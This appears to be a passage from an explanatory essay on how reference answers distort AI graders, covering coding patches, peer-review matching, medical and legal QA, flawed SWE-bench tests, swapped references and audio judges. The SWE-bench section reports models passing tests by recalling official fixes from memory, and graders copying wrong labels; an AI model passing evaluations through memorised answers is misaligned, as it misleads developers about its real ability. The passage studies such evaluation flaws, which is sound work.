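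The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, a fix to Django, a web framework. SWE-Judge gave the fix 4 points out of 4 with the reference and 1 out of 4 without it. The script had given the fix a zero, so under the table's rules the 4 is a false acceptance, although the paper presents it as a case where the reference protected a correct alternative.

The false rejection rates of 0.2% and 0.3% also have a simpler explanation. SWE-Judge awards up to 2 points for its reading of the code and up to 2 for the tests, and the pass mark for this comparison is half the total. A submission that passes all the tests already has half. If exactly half counts as a pass, no criticism of the code could fail that submission, so one would expect rates about this low with or without a reference.

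The human reviewers are not a fully independent check on this. They read the reference patch before the submission to establish the correct approach, and they also saw SWE-Judge's reasoning. They too could have been influenced by comparing the submission with the reference.

Guan and colleagues also argue that the reference doesn't hurt correct solutions. They sorted the submissions by the score that SWE-Judge gave with the reference, and found that the reference made almost no difference among the highest scorers. But a correct solution that lost marks for differing from the reference would be lower down, perhaps in the group that scored between 0.5 and 0.75, where SWE-Judge gave 0.136 more on average without the reference. Flawed fixes that SWE-Judge overrated without the reference would be in the same group, and we can't tell from the scores which of the two is more common.

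The gap was widest when agents did the whole job themselves, from setting up the software to testing the fix. The grader gave their code an average of 82.7% without the reference and 64.3% with it. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to score inflation when the grader lacks a reference, which may explain much of it. But their scoring guide for this task reserves the top code score for fixes that are, among other things, "highly aligned with gold direction", where "gold" means the reference patch. Some of the 18.4-point difference may therefore reflect how closely the code resembled the patch.

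The reference patch quite likely helps SWE-Judge catch incomplete fixes, since it shows edge cases that the bug report may not mention. It is still unclear whether the patch also leads SWE-Judge to reject some unusual but correct fixes. To find out, someone would have to collect working fixes that differ from the reference patch, have people who have never seen the patch confirm that they work, and count how many SWE-Judge rejects with and without the patch.

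## When the reference leaves out correct content or demands too much

A reference patch shows one way to fix a bug, and a reviewer's list shows the flaws that one reviewer noticed. Both can be accurate and still mislead a grader. The grader will mark down correct points that the reference leaves out if it treats the reference as complete, and it will mark down answers that already cover what the question asked if it treats every detail in the reference as required.

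### Three reviews of one paper

The scientific paper in the earlier example has eight real flaws, and the reviewer's list used as the reference includes four of them. Three models each review the paper. Review X contains five real flaws, two of which are on the list. Review Y contains only those two. Review Z contains the same two and three made-up ones.

| Review | Matching-based precision | Reference-based recall | F1 against the list | F1 against all eight flaws |
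|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2/5 | 2/4 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Y | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Z | 2/5 | 2/4 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Y ranks first when graded against the list, because the three extra flaws X reports lower its score exactly as much as the flaws Z invents lower Z's. When graded against all eight flaws, X scores nearly twice as high as Y, and Z comes last. An author trying to improve the paper would prefer X.

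Dropping precision doesn't help, because recall alone gives all three reviews 0.5 and would still give Z 0.5 if Z contained fifty invented flaws. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) also checks whether the AI review covers each human comment, using 20 computer architecture submissions. A validator marks each comment as "same", "partial" or "missed", and both "same" and "partial" count as hits. The paper lists its use of human reviews as ground truth among its assumptions and acknowledges that they are subjective and vary between reviewers.

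### Precision times coverage

Suppose a review makes n points, of which t are true and m match the list. If everything on the list is true and the matching step makes no mistakes, only true points can match, so

m/n = (t/n) × (m/t)

The left side is matching-based precision. On the right, t/n is true precision, the share of the review's points that are true, and m/t is the share of those true points that are also on the list. Now assume that the model's true points are no likelier to be on the list than any other real flaw. Then m/t will on average equal the coverage of the reference, which gives

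expected matching-based precision = true precision × coverage

With coverage of 50%, a model that never makes a false claim gets a measured precision of 50% on average, and a model with a true precision of 80% gets 40%. Anyone who takes the 40% at face value will think the second model is wrong more often than right. Under the same assumption, recall against the list is still right on average, because the list works like a random sample of the real flaws. Measured precision can also still be used to compare models, because every model's score is reduced by the same factor.

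Under this assumption, X was unlucky. Suppose the writer of Y adds three of the six remaining real flaws at random. Two of the six are on the list, so on average one addition matches and the average F1 is 0.67, the same as Y's score before the additions. One time in five, none of the three is on the list, as happened in X. Three invented flaws always lower the F1 to 0.44. So over many papers the score would separate true additions from false ones. It still wouldn't reward the true ones in this example, even though they raise the F1 against all eight flaws from 0.40 to 0.77.

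The assumption can fail in either direction. A model that sticks to complaints most reviewers make, such as a missing comparison, will have more than its share of true points on the list. Y and Z are examples, since all their true points are on it, and dividing by coverage to correct for the list's omissions would give Y a precision of 200%. A model that finds what reviewers tend to overlook loses more precision than the formula predicts. This can reverse the ranking of two models. A model with a true precision of 90% but only 30% of its true points on the list scores 27%, while one with a true precision of 60% and half of its true points on the list scores 30%.

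### How much one human review covers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals.

One human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another human had raised about the same paper. If reviewers found flaws independently, a single review would cover about 26% of a paper's flaws, and a reviewer who made no mistakes would get a matching-based precision of about 26% when graded against that review. This estimate is rough because reviewers probably gravitate to the same obvious flaws, which makes coverage look higher than it is, and some of their points are wrong, which makes it look lower.

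A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as another human did. Roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no similar point from a human reviewer, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of those points were correct. The scientists found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human on each paper, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

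Some unmatched points come from work that human reviewers tend to skip. An AI reviewer in the study read the source code behind a paper on molecular simulation and reported that the code passed a matrix to an equation solver with no safeguard for matrices on which the solver fails. Kim and colleagues note that human reviewers often skip code inspection because they lack the time. True points like this are less likely to be on a human reviewer's list, so the formula would overrate the reference here.

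A reference written by an AI reviewer would bias the score in the opposite direction. Two AI reviewers had 21.0% overlap on a pairwise measure, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. An AI reviewer's correct points are therefore probably more likely to appear in another AI's review than in a human's, so its matching-based precision could be higher even if it were no more accurate.

The formula also assumed that matching was error-free, which is optimistic. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that one broad strength named by Llama-4-Scout-17B matched six separate strengths in the human reviews, and so earned credit for all six. The paper therefore scores only weaknesses, which usually concern something specific and are much less prone to this over-matching. Some of it may remain, since "The experiments are not thorough enough" could match several items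 on a reviewer's list.

### Correct answers that look wrong

Reviews are an extreme case because they contain many points, but short answers raise the same difficulty. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva et al., 2026) sorts answers to open questions into eight classes by how they relate to the question and the reference. One of its questions is "Name three cities in Europe". Suppose the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid". The table lists the classes from most to least correct in the paper's ordering, which treats the first three as equally good.

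| Class | Example | Mean CAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid | 0.99 |
| Equivalent | Paris, Madrid and the capital of Italy | 0.87 |
| Alternative-correct | Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon | 0.32 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | 0.50 |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | 0.78 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | 0.38 |
| Invalid | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo | 0.15 |
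| Contradictory | There are no cities in Europe | 0.04 |

CAP (context-aware precision) is their own metric, and the scores are averages over answers that people had sorted into the classes. It turns the reference and the candidate into full statements and passes them to a small model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It does this in both directions:

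CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → candidate) + 0.15 × D(candidate → reference)

D is the probability that the second statement follows from the first, plus 0.3 times the probability that the two are neutral.

The formula explains the odd scores in the middle of the table. A partial answer such as "Paris and Rome" follows from the reference, so it gets full marks in the direction with the large weight and scores about 0.90 in the ideal case. An answer with a true addition gets about 0.40, because the addition isn't in the reference and so the answer doesn't follow from it. A correct alternative is neutral in both directions and gets 0.30. The actual averages of 0.78, 0.50 and 0.32 are fairly close. CAP scores an incomplete answer well above a complete one with a true remark added, and scores a different but equally good answer lower still.

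The older metrics generally did worse than CAP when Yotkova and colleagues tested them on 7,827 examples made from school and university exam questions. CAP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the intended order, against 0.27 for the next best, a trained metric called COMET. Some pairs had one overinclusive-valid and one overinclusive-invalid answer, the same problem as X and Z. CAP put the valid answer first in 69% of these pairs, and the other metrics did so in 28% to 42%. (Ties count as failures, so a figure below 50% doesn't always mean that a metric scored the invalid answer higher more often.) When the choice was between a correct alternative and a wrong answer, CAP put the correct one first in 73% of pairs, and the word-overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR did so in 36% to 40%.

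Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each of these test answers to fit an assigned class, so they don't show how often each class occurs. To measure that, people labelled 2,997 answers that three models gave to 1,000 of the questions. Of these, 38% were either correct alternatives (579) or correct with true additions (552). Only 29 combined the correct answer with a false addition. So when one of these models added something to a correct answer, a grader that treated every addition as an error would have been wrong about 95% of the time. CAP also failed seriously on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, scoring correct alternatives lower on average (0.27) than invalid answers (0.39).

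These shares wouldn't hold for harder questions, where models invent more. The questions were also originally multiple-choice, and the reference is whichever of the few options was correct. Without the options, other answers may be just as good, so correct alternatives are probably more common here than in a set written for open answers. The study also tests automatic metrics, whereas a large language model would have learned in training that Vienna is in Europe, whether or not the reference mentions it.

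### More than one reference

If one reference covers too little, collecting more can help. Three independent reviews that each covered 26% of a paper's flaws would together cover about 59%. Reviews that overlap more, as the AI reviews did, would add less.

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) measured how extra references affect language-model graders in medicine. Patients sent in questions with photographs of skin conditions (DermaVQA) or wounds (WoundcareVQA), and medical experts wrote several reference answers to each. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded answers from three models, and doctors rated the same answers. The doctors could see the references but could depart from them. The table gives the correlation between each grader's scores and the doctors' overall ratings, averaged over three ways of calculating it.

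| Dataset | Grader | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoundcareVQA | GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| DermaVQA | GPT-4o | 0.184 | 0.422 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.138 | 0.443 | 0.458 | 0.414 |

Each added reference helped both graders on the wound questions in WoundcareVQA. On the skin-condition questions in DermaVQA, the first reference more than doubled the correlation, but the rest added nothing consistent. GPT-4o did best there with one reference and Gemini with two. Each test set has only about 100 questions and 300 answers, so the small declines on DermaVQA may be noise. The rise on WoundcareVQA is easier to believe because it is steady and appears with both graders.

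Yim and colleagues suggest that the DermaVQA references vary too much. Some come from an online forum, and dermatologists wrote others for the study. Experts are also more likely to disagree about a diagnosis from a photograph than about advice on a wound. If one expert suspects a wart and another a corn, the grader has to decide how to handle both answers.

The effect of adding references probably also depends on how the grader combines them. Each extra reference widens the range of acceptable answers if a candidate only has to agree with one, but makes the test harder if the candidate has to cover what all of them contain. One of the Chinese grading prompts in *MORQA* takes the first approach and gives full marks to a complete answer that is consistent with at least one reference. The English version of that prompt has no such rule, and no experiment in the paper compares the two approaches.

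Three references still weren't enough to recognise good answers reliably. In a further test on WoundcareVQA, the researchers took one expert's answer out of the reference set and had GPT-4o grade it against the other two. The experts' English answers averaged 0.55 out of 1, although human experts judged 97.5% of such answers acceptable. GPT-4o's answers got 0.61 from the same grader and 0.86 from the human experts. The grader therefore ranked the model above the doctors, whom the human experts had ranked first. The comparison isn't quite even, since GPT-4o was grading its own answers and had three references for them instead of two. But neither difference explains why the experts' answers lost nearly half the marks when other experts accepted almost all such answers.

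### References with more detail than the question needs

A long reference can cause a different problem by making a complete answer look incomplete. Suppose a question requires two points, but the reference contains five because its author added background and a citation. An answer with the two required points is complete, but its recall against the reference is only 40%. Adding the flaws X had found to the reference would have helped X, but here the additions lower a complete answer's recall.

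Official answers to legal questions often include more than is needed to answer the question. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions about fire-safety rules that people submitted to a South Korean government portal, along with the National Fire Agency's replies. One person asked whether to measure the area of a floor with an open corridor from the outer boundary or from the inner wall. The agency replied that it should be measured from the centrelines of the structure, and cited articles of two decrees. "From the centrelines, not the inner wall" would answer the question, but a strict grader could fail that answer for lacking the citations.

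GPT-4o graded the models' answers in this study. Its prompt asked for a 1 if the answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", where the gold answer is the official reply. That wording makes the reference the measure of how much an answer has to contain, whatever the question needs. Two of the researchers then marked GPT-4o's answers themselves, with the official replies and the relevant laws in front of them. These are the results as shares of all the answers:

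| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader falsely rejected 10.8% of all answers and falsely accepted 0.9%. In terms of the rates defined earlier, it rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the incorrect ones. It agreed with the human grading on 88.3% of answers, but almost all of its errors were false rejections, so it gave the model a score of 62.1% instead of the 72.0% from human grading.

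Overly detailed references may account for only some of the false rejections. Chae and colleagues give two explanations. In one part of the paper, they say the grader rejects correct answers that are less specific than it requires, which fits a reference that demands too much. In another, they say false rejections occur mainly when the reference is brief and the model's answer is more detailed, which fits a reference that leaves out correct content. They don't count how many cases fall under each explanation.

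The one false rejection it prints belongs to the second group and isn't clear-cut. The question was whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air can do without fire detectors. The official reply is that the ramp may count as a place where moving air keeps detectors from working, and that the owner should consult the local fire station. The model listed eight kinds of exempt places, including the relevant one but also bathrooms and press factories. The humans accepted this answer, but the grader rejected it. The paper tentatively attributes the rejection to the missing advice to consult the fire station, although the reason could also be that the list leaves the owner to work out which item applies.

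People can also require an answer to include an incidental detail. In the paper's printed example of a false acceptance, someone asks when to inspect a military building whose approval date is unknown. The official reply refers the person to the Ministry of National Defense, while the model's answer suggests asking the fire authorities. The grader accepted the model's answer, but the humans rejected it. Part of the paper supports the humans, saying the answer lacks a necessary detail, but the commentary beside the example calls the model's advice functionally equivalent. The disagreement is about whether a correct answer had to name the ministry, which the question alone doesn't settle.

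### Tests that require one particular fix

Even when tests are used for grading, they may have been written around a reference solution. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding models, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model sees the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its own fix counts as correct only if it passes all the tests, including tests that the project's developers submitted with the official fix and that the model never sees.

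OpenAI helped to create this benchmark in 2024 by having engineers filter out unfair problems. Two years later it gave up on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the problems:

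- In 35.5%, the tests enforce details of the official fix that a correct solution doesn't need. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for functions that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI calls these tests wide.
- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

A narrow test can reject a correct solution, as in one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The official fix introduces a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the bug report doesn't mention it. A programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests check the code's behaviour.

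The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The official fix corrected three separate bugs in one function, but the benchmark's description covers only the last. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. This is a stricter form of the legal problem, since the reference includes two fixes that the model was never asked to make.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which is where one would expect broken tests. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. When OpenAI published the audit, the best reported score was 80.9%, which left about 19% unsolved. Faulty problems could account for much of that 19%, though the faulty and unsolved problems needn't be the same ones, because models pass some of the faulty problems.

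Models can pass such tests by remembering the official fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. In a separate check, all the leading models tested could reproduce some official fixes or problem descriptions from memory. When a test requires an arbitrary detail of the reference, a model that has seen the reference has an advantage over one that can solve the problem but hasn't seen it.

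OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests and requirements missing from the prompt are again among the main causes. Yet the best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which would be impossible if every broken task rejected every solution. Some faults make tasks easier to pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks judged that in 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common fault was tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

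## When the reference is wrong

Some references are false because the person who wrote them made a mistake or because the facts have since changed. In *No Free Labels*, graders did considerably worse with wrong references than with right ones. How they fail depends on whether they follow the reference or override it with their own knowledge.

Suppose a question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Shere Khan, the tiger, but the answer key might wrongly say Bing Russell, an American actor. There are four ways to pair a right or wrong reference with a candidate that matches it or differs from it:

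| Reference | Candidate | Grader that follows the reference | Grader that knows the book and overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Accepts | Accepts |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Rejects | Rejects |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Accepts (false acceptance) | Rejects |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Rejects (false rejection) | Accepts |

The apparent advantage of the last column depends on the grader being right. If the grader's own answer for the enemy is Kaa, the python, it could reject Shere Khan even when the reference is correct. Its verdicts then depend on its own knowledge, which a developer can't see from the answer key and which changes when a new model does the grading.

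### Swapping true references for false ones

The Bing Russell reference comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues deliberately gave graders false references. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. For a random swap, they replaced the true reference with an answer of the same type from another question. For a plausible swap, they used a false but believable answer written by GPT-5. For example, the true reference for one SciQ question is that Iceland is made up of a series of volcanoes, and the plausible swap is glaciers. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen graders in the study judged it wrong when asked directly.

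GPT-4o then wrote two candidates for each question, one giving the true answer and one the false answer, and the graders marked both with each reference. Accuracy (ACC) here is the share of verdicts that follow the reference, true or false, and the main measure is the gap between the two accuracies:

RPAG = ACC(original references) − ACC(swapped references)

The reference-polarity accuracy gap (RPAG) is 0 for a grader that always follows the reference. A grader that always relies on its own correct knowledge scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, so its gap is 100 points. A grader that rejects every answer scores 50% with either set, so its gap is also 0.

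The table shows results for seven of the thirteen graders on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps. The last two columns show how they graded when the reference was false.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
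| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

(The last column is everything the graders did not mark incorrect. The prompt also allowed a verdict of "not attempted", so some of these may not be true acceptances.)

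GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B score close to 50% because they reject nearly everything. They reject the false answer even though it matches the reference, and the true answer presumably because it doesn't. To be accepted, an answer apparently has to agree with both the reference and the grader's own knowledge, which is impossible when the two conflict. Llama-3.3-70B relies on its own knowledge more often and accepts more true answers than false ones. The small reasoning version of Qwen-3 accepts most of both. Lee and colleagues attribute the drops to graders relying too much on their own knowledge, which is probably right, but this leads different graders to quite different verdicts.

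Plausible swaps did less damage. On SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 92.0% to 78.8% and GPT-4o from 99.1% to 77.1%. The drops were generally smaller on the other three sets, and on PopQA most graders lost less than two points with plausible swaps. Many PopQA questions ask who somebody is, so even a random name makes sense as an answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that SciQ is hardest because the graders know its scientific facts well. Random swaps may also be stranger there, since another question's answer often doesn't fit the sentence.

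### When graders override

In a further test, Lee and colleagues took the questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original reference and used the grader's answer as the swapped reference. The gap in accuracy between the two references nearly vanished. Lee and colleagues conclude that graders can follow a reference when it agrees with their beliefs. But the original reference in this test contradicted the grader's answer. If accuracy was high with both references, graders also followed references they disagreed with, perhaps because their beliefs were weak.

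Graders seem to override the reference mainly where they have firm knowledge, and two other results fit that reading. Graders objected more when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. On FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones.

Instructions helped only partly. Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the reference, which cut its gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict widened the gap to 66.2. They read 50 random-swap cases in which GPT-4o followed the reference without reasoning but departed from it with reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge in its reasoning. In the Mowgli example, its reasoning included the claim that the reference is incorrect and the answer should be Shere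 Khan. With plausible swaps, though, reasoning narrowed the gap on all four question sets, such as from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA.

### Whether stronger graders do better

Lee and colleagues claim that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, and their data support this for models without built-in reasoning. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap for Qwen-2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion, even though larger models have more scientific knowledge with which to detect a wrong reference.

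The claim doesn't hold for the reasoning models. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points on the same test, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version and 40.0 for the smaller reasoning model. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points, and at most 2.8 on any question set with either kind of swap. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statements that all graders suffer substantial drops and that the problem is a fundamental limitation.

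Writing out its reasoning first made GPT-4o worse on the same test, so that step alone doesn't explain how these models behaved. Their training may have made them better at following the grading instructions, but the experiment doesn't isolate training from other differences between the models. GPT-5 was the newest of the thirteen graders, so this behaviour may well have become more common since.

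### A fault or a safeguard

GPT-5 is the best grader in the table by this experiment's measure, but the worst when its grades are checked against the truth, because with a false reference it accepted 98.8% of the false answers and at most 8.2% of the true ones.

Lee and colleagues hold that a grader should apply the reference it gets, even when its own answer would differ. One good reason is that facts change, and a reference written last week may name an office holder who took over after the grader's training ended. Another is that some question sets use deliberately counterfactual answers. A grader that overrides the reference in these cases marks correct answers wrong, and the developer may never find out.

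Overriding the reference makes more sense when the answer key contains mistakes. As a rough calculation, let e be the share of references that are wrong and g the share of questions the grader itself would get wrong, and suppose these errors are independent. The reference is right and the grader wrong on (1 − e)g of the questions, while the grader is right and the reference wrong on e(1 − g). The first share is larger whenever g is larger than e, so a grader should override only if it makes fewer mistakes than the answer key.

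If a grader gets 10% of the questions wrong and 3% of the references are wrong, the reference is right in about 78% of the disagreements in which one side is right. If 30% of the references are wrong, the grader is right in about 79% of them. These figures assume independent errors, but the errors won't be fully independent in practice, since both the grader and the person who wrote the reference can get a hard question wrong.

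Even where overriding the reference would help, the graders in this experiment did it badly. Real mistakes in answer keys are probably more like the plausible swaps than the random ones. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the answers that repeated the error and at most 6.3% of the true answers. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 94.1% of the answers that repeated the error and at most 36.5% of the true ones.

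### Error rates in answer keys

The share of wrong references varies between benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2021 estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten standard test sets. It also notes that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions in Arabic, to about 96%.

Some newer and harder benchmarks are much worse. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit questions from six physics benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions meant to be very difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got no credit on any attempt at 98 of its 202 questions. The physicists attributed only 8 of these failures to the model, 4 to the grader rejecting a correct answer, and 86 to a faulty question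 or reference.

That makes at least 43% of the 202 questions faulty, but not all 86 had a wrong answer in the key, because the category also includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. In CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, the answer to one question is an energy that depends on an unspecified convention, and two common conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. A grader that follows the reference will reject an answer that uses the other convention.

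After Ansari and colleagues excluded the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on this benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This rise is less impressive than it looks because the physicists audited only questions that the model had failed. Removing 86 questions on which the model scored zero from the 202 would alone raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%. Any question the model passed by matching a wrong reference stayed in the benchmark.

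CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives a cleaner comparison because the physicists audited every question. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grading procedure, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The faulty materials had clearly lowered the model's score a lot, although the repairs also involved some expert judgment.

Benchmarks outside physics also have high error rates. Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to its title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong. *SALUS* (2026) examined Spider and BIRD, two benchmarks in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database query. It used AI agents to flag errors, then corrected the totals using 200 hand-labelled tasks from each benchmark. It estimated error rates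 of 27% for Spider and 37% for the November 2025 update of BIRD, each with a margin of about six points. The estimate for BIRD before the update was 39%, so the maintainers' review seems to have fixed few of the errors.

At error rates like these, a strong grader could well be right more often than the answer key. If the key's error rate were 3%, the grader would need to be more than 97% accurate to do that. A developer who doesn't know the error rate can't tell which case applies, and the same uncertainty affects any model trained on rewards from the key.

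### Graders that repeat a wrong label

The opposite failure is to follow a wrong reference when the evidence is available. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested this with six models that can listen to recordings. Each grader heard a clip and had to name the speaker's emotion from eight options or the language from four. The prompt also contained a reference label, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. (The graders were naming what they heard instead of marking a separate answer, so the test isolates how far a reference sways their conclusion.)

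The reference-follow rate is the probability that the grader gives the reference label when that label is wrong:

RF = Pr(grader's label = reference label | reference label is wrong)

A grader may also land on the wrong label by accident. With K options, Park and colleagues put the chance rate at 1/(K − 1), which is 14% for emotions and 33% for languages. Their corrected rate is

corrected RF = max(0, (RF − chance) / (1 − chance))

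This is 0 at or below chance and 1 for a grader that always repeats the wrong label.

They put the same wrong label in four places: before the question, after it, in the system instruction, which sets a model's general task, and in a hint within the grading rubric. These are the uncorrected rates for emotion, beside each grader's accuracy when it had only the recording:

| Grader | Accuracy with audio alone | Before question | After question | System instruction | Rubric hint |
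|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 68% | 63% | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 95% | 45% | 87% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 77% | 87% | 64% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 30% | 49% | 18% | 57% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 16% | 41% | 27% | 33% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 17% | 5% | 25% | 4% | 9% |

The label's position made a large difference. On the same recordings, GPT-Audio repeated the label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it was in the rubric hint. No position was safest for every grader. A label in the rubric hint had the most influence on three of the six graders but the least on Gemini-3-Flash.

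GPT-Audio's accuracy on emotion was 98% with a correct label, up from 29% with the recording alone, but its results with wrong labels show that it was mostly copying the label. A developer who tested it only with correct references would think it was excellent at hearing emotion.

Copying was much rarer for language, which most of the graders could identify by ear. After the correction for chance, only Audio-Flamingo-3 clearly followed the wrong label, with a rate of 0.83 for the rubric hint. Park and colleagues say the others stayed at chance, but their correction hides some copying. It uses a chance rate of 33%, which fits a grader that always gets the language wrong and picks among the three wrong options at random. GPT-Audio was right 99% of the time without a label, so it would almost never have given the wrong language by accident. When the rubric hint contained a wrong label, GPT-Audio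 gave that label 27% of the time. The correction turns this into 0 because 27% is below 33%.

All six graders followed a wrong label more often when it was presented as a classifier's output than when it was given as a plain reference. Park and colleagues tested this by supplying a written description of the recording that included a wrong label from a specialist emotion classifier. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking repeated the classifier's label in 91% of cases and the reference label in 30%.

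The text graders often rejected a false reference when their own knowledge of the fact was strong, and most of the audio graders resisted a wrong label when they could recognise the language. Both results suggest that a grader relies most on the reference where its own knowledge is weakest and it is least able to detect a mistake, although Voxtral largely ignored the emotion labels, right or wrong, despite being poor at emotions. Overriding the reference is therefore likely to catch errors in easy answer keys, but it will help less with expert questions, whose keys can contain many errors.

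### References that the grader writes itself

A developer with no trustworthy reference can have the grader write one. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eleven models. Each model answered a question, then graded answers from three generally weaker models, with its own answer in the prompt as the reference.

This helps because graders without a reference tend to be too generous. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the eleven graders overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. When a grader had answered a question correctly, using its own answer as the reference raised its F1 for spotting wrong candidates from between 0.46 and 0.75 to between 0.78 and 0.97. The comparison made the grader use knowledge it already had.

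When the grader's own answer was wrong, the method made its verdicts worse. In the paper's example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie, which leaves 17. If the grader leaves out the gift, it gets 27. That answer goes into the prompt as the reference, so a candidate's correct answer of 17 looks wrong and an incorrect answer of 27 looks right.

The prompt instructs the grader to solve the question again and compare its result with both the reference and the candidate. But the same model wrote the reference, so it is quite likely to repeat its mistake, particularly as Lin and colleagues used the setting that makes its output least random. The second attempt then seems to confirm the reference. The prompt labels the text a reference answer without identifying its source.

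A grader is also least likely to override a wrong reference when it wrote that reference itself. Lee and colleagues found almost no gap when the swapped reference was the grader's own answer, even though that answer disagreed with the key. Any protection a grader gets from overriding someone else's mistake is therefore largely missing when the mistake is its own.

The method therefore depends on the grader answering questions correctly. If a grader answers 70% of questions correctly, always follows its own answer, and makes errors unrelated to the candidate's, it will reject 30% of correct candidate answers. The real figure may be lower because models tend to get the same easy questions right. On MMLU Pro, self-written references improved grading once the grader answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ between datasets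 and recommend the method only for models that already answer well in the field they are grading.

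## How the reference's wording, style and score affect the grade

A correct and complete reference can still distort the grade. In the library story, the reference is "The council will close the Mill Road library to save £200,000 a year." Suppose one candidate copies that sentence and another reads "Mill Road library is to shut, which will cut the council's costs by £200,000 a year." Both contain the same facts, so a grader that scores the first higher is rewarding its wording.

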